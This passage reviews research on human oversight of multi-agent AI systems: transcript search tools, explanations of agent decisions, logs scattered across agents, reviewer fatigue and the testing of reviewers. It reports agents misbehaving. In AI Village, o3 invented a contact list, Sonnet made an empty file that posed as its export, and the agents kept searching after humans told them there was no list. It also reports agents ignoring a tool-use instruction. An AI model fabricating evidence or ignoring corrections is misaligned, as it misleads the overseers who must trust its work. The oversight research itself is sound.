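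Other tools help people decide which transcripts to read. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the research organisation Transluce that searches agents' transcripts for unexpected behaviour and faults in the test environment. It reports that in one case agents were failing because their environment lacked software packages they had tried to use, and that adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate on the InterCode benchmark from 68.6% to 78%. Transluce's documentation explains how users can turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into detailed rules for a language model to apply, and how they can record their own judgments of particular runs.

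The InterCode result is good evidence that Docent can find a real fault, but it doesn't show what users overlook when a model chooses what they read. Nobody seems to have measured that the way Epperson and colleagues did for AGDebugger.

The UK's AI Security Institute advises people to read at least a few transcripts themselves and uses language models for part of the remaining review. Its review found problems that a success rate would not show. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages contained something like "the task can't be solved with the information provided". The institute had also told agents to call a tool on every turn, but two of them did so on less than half of their turns.

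### Explaining a choice among rivals

A person who has found the important message may still not understand why an agent sent it. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (Orner, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. It argues that feature attribution often gives many irrelevant details and omits what people need to know. In Diplomacy, for example, feature attribution can score how much each army's move contributes to a plan. The researchers found these scores hard to interpret in early trials, and the scores didn't show how the plan would affect allies and enemies.

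They also object to using Shapley values for these games because the players usually don't share a payoff to divide. This objection applies to scoring agents as members of a team, as Lu and colleagues did, but not to scoring the messages behind one agent's decision.

Orner and colleagues instead simulate what could happen next and show people three things:

- **Expected payoffs:** how well each agent is likely to do if the agent takes the action. The software fixes the action, simulates the next turn many times and averages each agent's results, including the estimated value of its new position.
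- **Likely actions:** what the other agents will probably do.
- **Shared interests:** whether two agents tend to do well in the same simulations. This is the correlation between their payoffs when no action is fixed, from −1 for opposed interests to 1 for shared ones.

For example, if the seller's agent offers to deliver the table on Thursday, the expected payoffs might show that the offer helps the seller, because the buyer stops looking elsewhere, but slightly hurts the buyer, who may wait at home for nothing. Scoring each word of the offer would not show this.

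The first user study had 23 Diplomacy players and used a version of the game without messages. Each player saw three board positions, each with a better and a worse plan, and answered the same questions before and after an explanation. The table shows how often their answers changed in the direction the researchers expected.

| Change after the explanation | Likely actions | Payoffs and shared interests | All three |
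|---|---|---|---|
| More willing to choose the better plan | 57% | 65% | 65% |
| Less willing to choose the worse plan | 52% | 43% | 57% |
| Reported a better understanding of the effects on friends and enemies | 23% | 36% | 41% |

The second study is closer to a supervisor's situation. In it, three GPT-4 agents accused of a robbery exchange private messages, then each declares the others innocent or guilty. Thirty-three computer science students read an agent's conversations and chose which of two messages it should send next. After they saw the expected payoffs and shared interests, 73% of their answers moved towards the message with the higher expected payoff and 5% moved away. Their view of which other agent was friendlier moved in the expected direction 59% of the time. They said they understood the messages' influence better in 30% of cases and less well in 8%.

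These results show that the explanations persuaded people, but not that people could tell a good explanation from a bad one. The "better" message was the one with the higher expected payoff, and the explanation displayed that payoff, so anyone who believed the explanation would do well. A fairer test would include some wrong explanations to see whether people rejected them. The researchers also excluded five students who said they didn't understand the explanations, so the percentages may be too high for readers in general.

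Explanations of this kind can be wrong. The software predicted what the GPT-4 agents would do by always taking the model's most probable next token. This sometimes produced outcomes that were unlikely when the agents ran with normal randomness, so Orner and colleagues left the likely actions out of the second study.

People can also learn about agents from their messages alone. The researchers had given each GPT-4 agent one of three personalities: a con artist, a trusting and honest person, or a politician. Two readers who saw only the messages identified the personalities correctly 87% and 93% of the time. The personalities were exaggerated, though, so an agent with a subtler reason to mislead would probably be harder to spot.

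### Explanations from simulated alternatives

People often explain an event by imagining what would have happened if something had been different. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a method that automates this. A language model receives a question about an agent's action and tests possible answers in a simulator. It can add or remove an agent, make one behave differently, or ask what an agent was doing at a certain time. After up to ten rounds, it writes an explanation.

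The agents it explained were simulated cars controlled by conventional planning software, not language models. In one scenario, a car changes lanes after another cuts in front of it. When the language model removes the second car, the first stays in its lane, which is good evidence that the second car caused the lane change.

The evaluation used another language model, Claude 3.5, instead of human participants to rate the explanations and to predict each car's goal and next action from them. The researchers tested five explainer models on ten scenarios and compared AXIS with the same models writing explanations without the simulator.

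| Measure | Explainers that improved with AXIS | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, from 1 to 5 | 5 of 5 | +0.23 to +0.64 |
| Preference, from 1 to 5 | 2 of 5 | −0.45 to +0.80 |
| Predicting the car's goal | 4 of 5 | 0 to +23 percentage points |
| Predicting the car's next action | 2 of 5 | −14 to +36 percentage points |

The comparison gives AXIS an advantage because it produced an explanation in each round, and the researchers reported the one with the best combined score for correctness and preference. The models without the simulator had no such series to choose from. The prediction scores are also consistent with only 22 questions per explainer, in which case GPT-4.1's improvement from 59% to 73% in predicting goals would be a difference of three questions.

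The results suggest that a poor explanation can be worse than none. Claude correctly predicted the next action 53% of the time without an explanation, but 27% of the time with explanations that Llama 3.3 wrote without the simulator.

AXIS did worse when a car behaved irrationally or another vehicle was hidden from view. The language models seemed to treat all the cars as following the rules, so they never tested what would happen if one didn't, a test that a supervisor looking into misconduct would need.

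Gyevnár and colleagues call for a study with people, partly because Claude marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances that a human reader might not want. Applying the method to conversations would require simulating the other agents, which is difficult when they belong to someone else.

### Readable logs that nobody can put together

All of these studies gave the reader a single conversation or scene. In an organisation, the relevant text may be spread over many agents' logs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, calls this problem oversight illegibility. Each log may be readable, but the planning and discussion that led to a decision are divided among several agents, so no log contains the whole explanation.

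In one of their hypothetical examples, a contractor asks a company's assistant to book a trip to Sydney. The assistant passes on an accurate request that doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent usually deals with executives from head office, so it books a business-class flight from there. The assistant's log shows a faithful summary and the booking agent's log shows a valid booking. A reviewer would have to compare the two to notice that the booking agent had guessed the missing details.

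In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and files, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a name that made it look like an export of the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days looking for the list. Someone who read only a later agent's log would have seen a sensible search for a document that other agents had mentioned. People watching the experiment noticed the mistake, but the agents kept searching even after people repeatedly told them there was no list.

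Reid and colleagues recommend that agents hand over work on a standard form that states the task, the sender, the receiver and the relevant context. In the Sydney example, an empty field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask. They also suggest a diagram of how information flows between agents, and search and summary tools such as Docent.

The paper doesn't evaluate how well these measures work, but it proposes a useful test. An organisation can pick some finished jobs and ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have stepped in. It can then record how accurate the reviewers were, how long they took, which handoffs they missed and how confident they felt. Confidence matters because a clear summary can make a reviewer feel well informed even if it leaves out the cause.

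### Who can read which messages

Reconstruction also depends on access to the logs. Reid and colleagues divide groups of agents into three tiers according to the rules that bind everyone involved.

| Tier | What a supervisor can usually read | What the supervisor lacks |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs all the agents | Every agent's messages and logs | A single record that connects them, unless someone builds one |
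| Several organisations follow agreed rules | Its own agents' logs, the messages they exchange with others, and anything the rules require others to share | The other agents' instructions, reasoning and internal messages |
| Agents meet in an open environment | Its own agents' logs and the messages they exchange | Often, reliable information about who runs the other agents |

An organisation can move to a different tier without noticing. For example, if a company builds a customer-service agent for people and a customer uses their own agent to contact it, some of the information needed to explain the conversation is in logs that the company can't read.

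Suppose the buyer and the seller of the table use a marketplace with agreed rules. If the van doesn't arrive, the two owners' logs may not match. The marketplace could keep a shared log in which any later changes can be detected, and require both sides to sign their agents' records. Signing would stop an owner from later denying that they submitted a record, but it wouldn't prove that the record was true.

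Records of individual deals can be complete without showing what the whole market is doing. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to an energy supplier after a small price cut. The supplier then raises its price, and the agents all move again. Each customer's log shows a sensible decision, but only someone who can combine data from many customers can see the instability.

Organisations may be able to share such data without sharing transcripts. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Patterns can show that something is wrong across a market, but not why a particular agent acted as it did.

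On Moltbook, an open environment, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Organisations can adopt voluntary standards that link agents to their owners, but nobody can make all other owners adopt them.

### Whether people can stay involved

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. People who face long logs and repeated requests for approval get tired, start to trust the agents' suggestions and approve them with less thought. Because the agents now do most of the work, people also get less practice at it and become worse at recognising mistakes. If developers then train models on these approvals, the models may learn to write plans that are easy to approve rather than sound.

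Lisanne Bainbridge described part of this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in during a rare emergency.

Mitchell and colleagues support their argument with research on automation, AI writing tools and coding assistants, including a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. This research makes the argument plausible for groups of agents, but little of it comes from people who supervised such groups for months, so nobody knows how large the effect would be.

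Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations, search tools and logs will give people what they need, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and that a tired reader may accept them without checking. In a small study, the AGDebugger tool did not improve people's descriptions of errors. This result gives modest support to their concerns, but a study that small can't show what trained staff would achieve with a better tool.

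Selective review is a more promising response because it gives people less to read. At 250 words a minute, someone could read about 17 conversations like those in the AGDebugger study in an eight-hour day without a break. Reid and colleagues suggest letting automatic rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, and sending unusual, serious or irreversible ones to people. They would also limit each reviewer's workload and slow the agents down when the queue gets too long. People still need to check a random sample of the actions the rules let through to find out what the rules miss.

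Mitchell and colleagues also propose changing the reviewer's job. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and look at a whole unit of work at once instead of approving every step. Employers could rotate reviewers between tasks, have them do some of the work without AI, and keep the job separate from people who benefit when an agent gets approval. These measures take time, which may make them unpopular with companies that adopted agents to save time.

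A company can check whether its reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in the agents' work. This is more informative than timing them, because a reviewer may speed up through experience as well as carelessness. But a precise estimate requires many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 has a measured success rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%.

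Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, as they were for some of the automatic detectors tested on failure logs. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest also using real past cases. Reviewers with plenty of time first establish what went wrong in each case, and the company then measures how much other reviewers catch under their normal workload.
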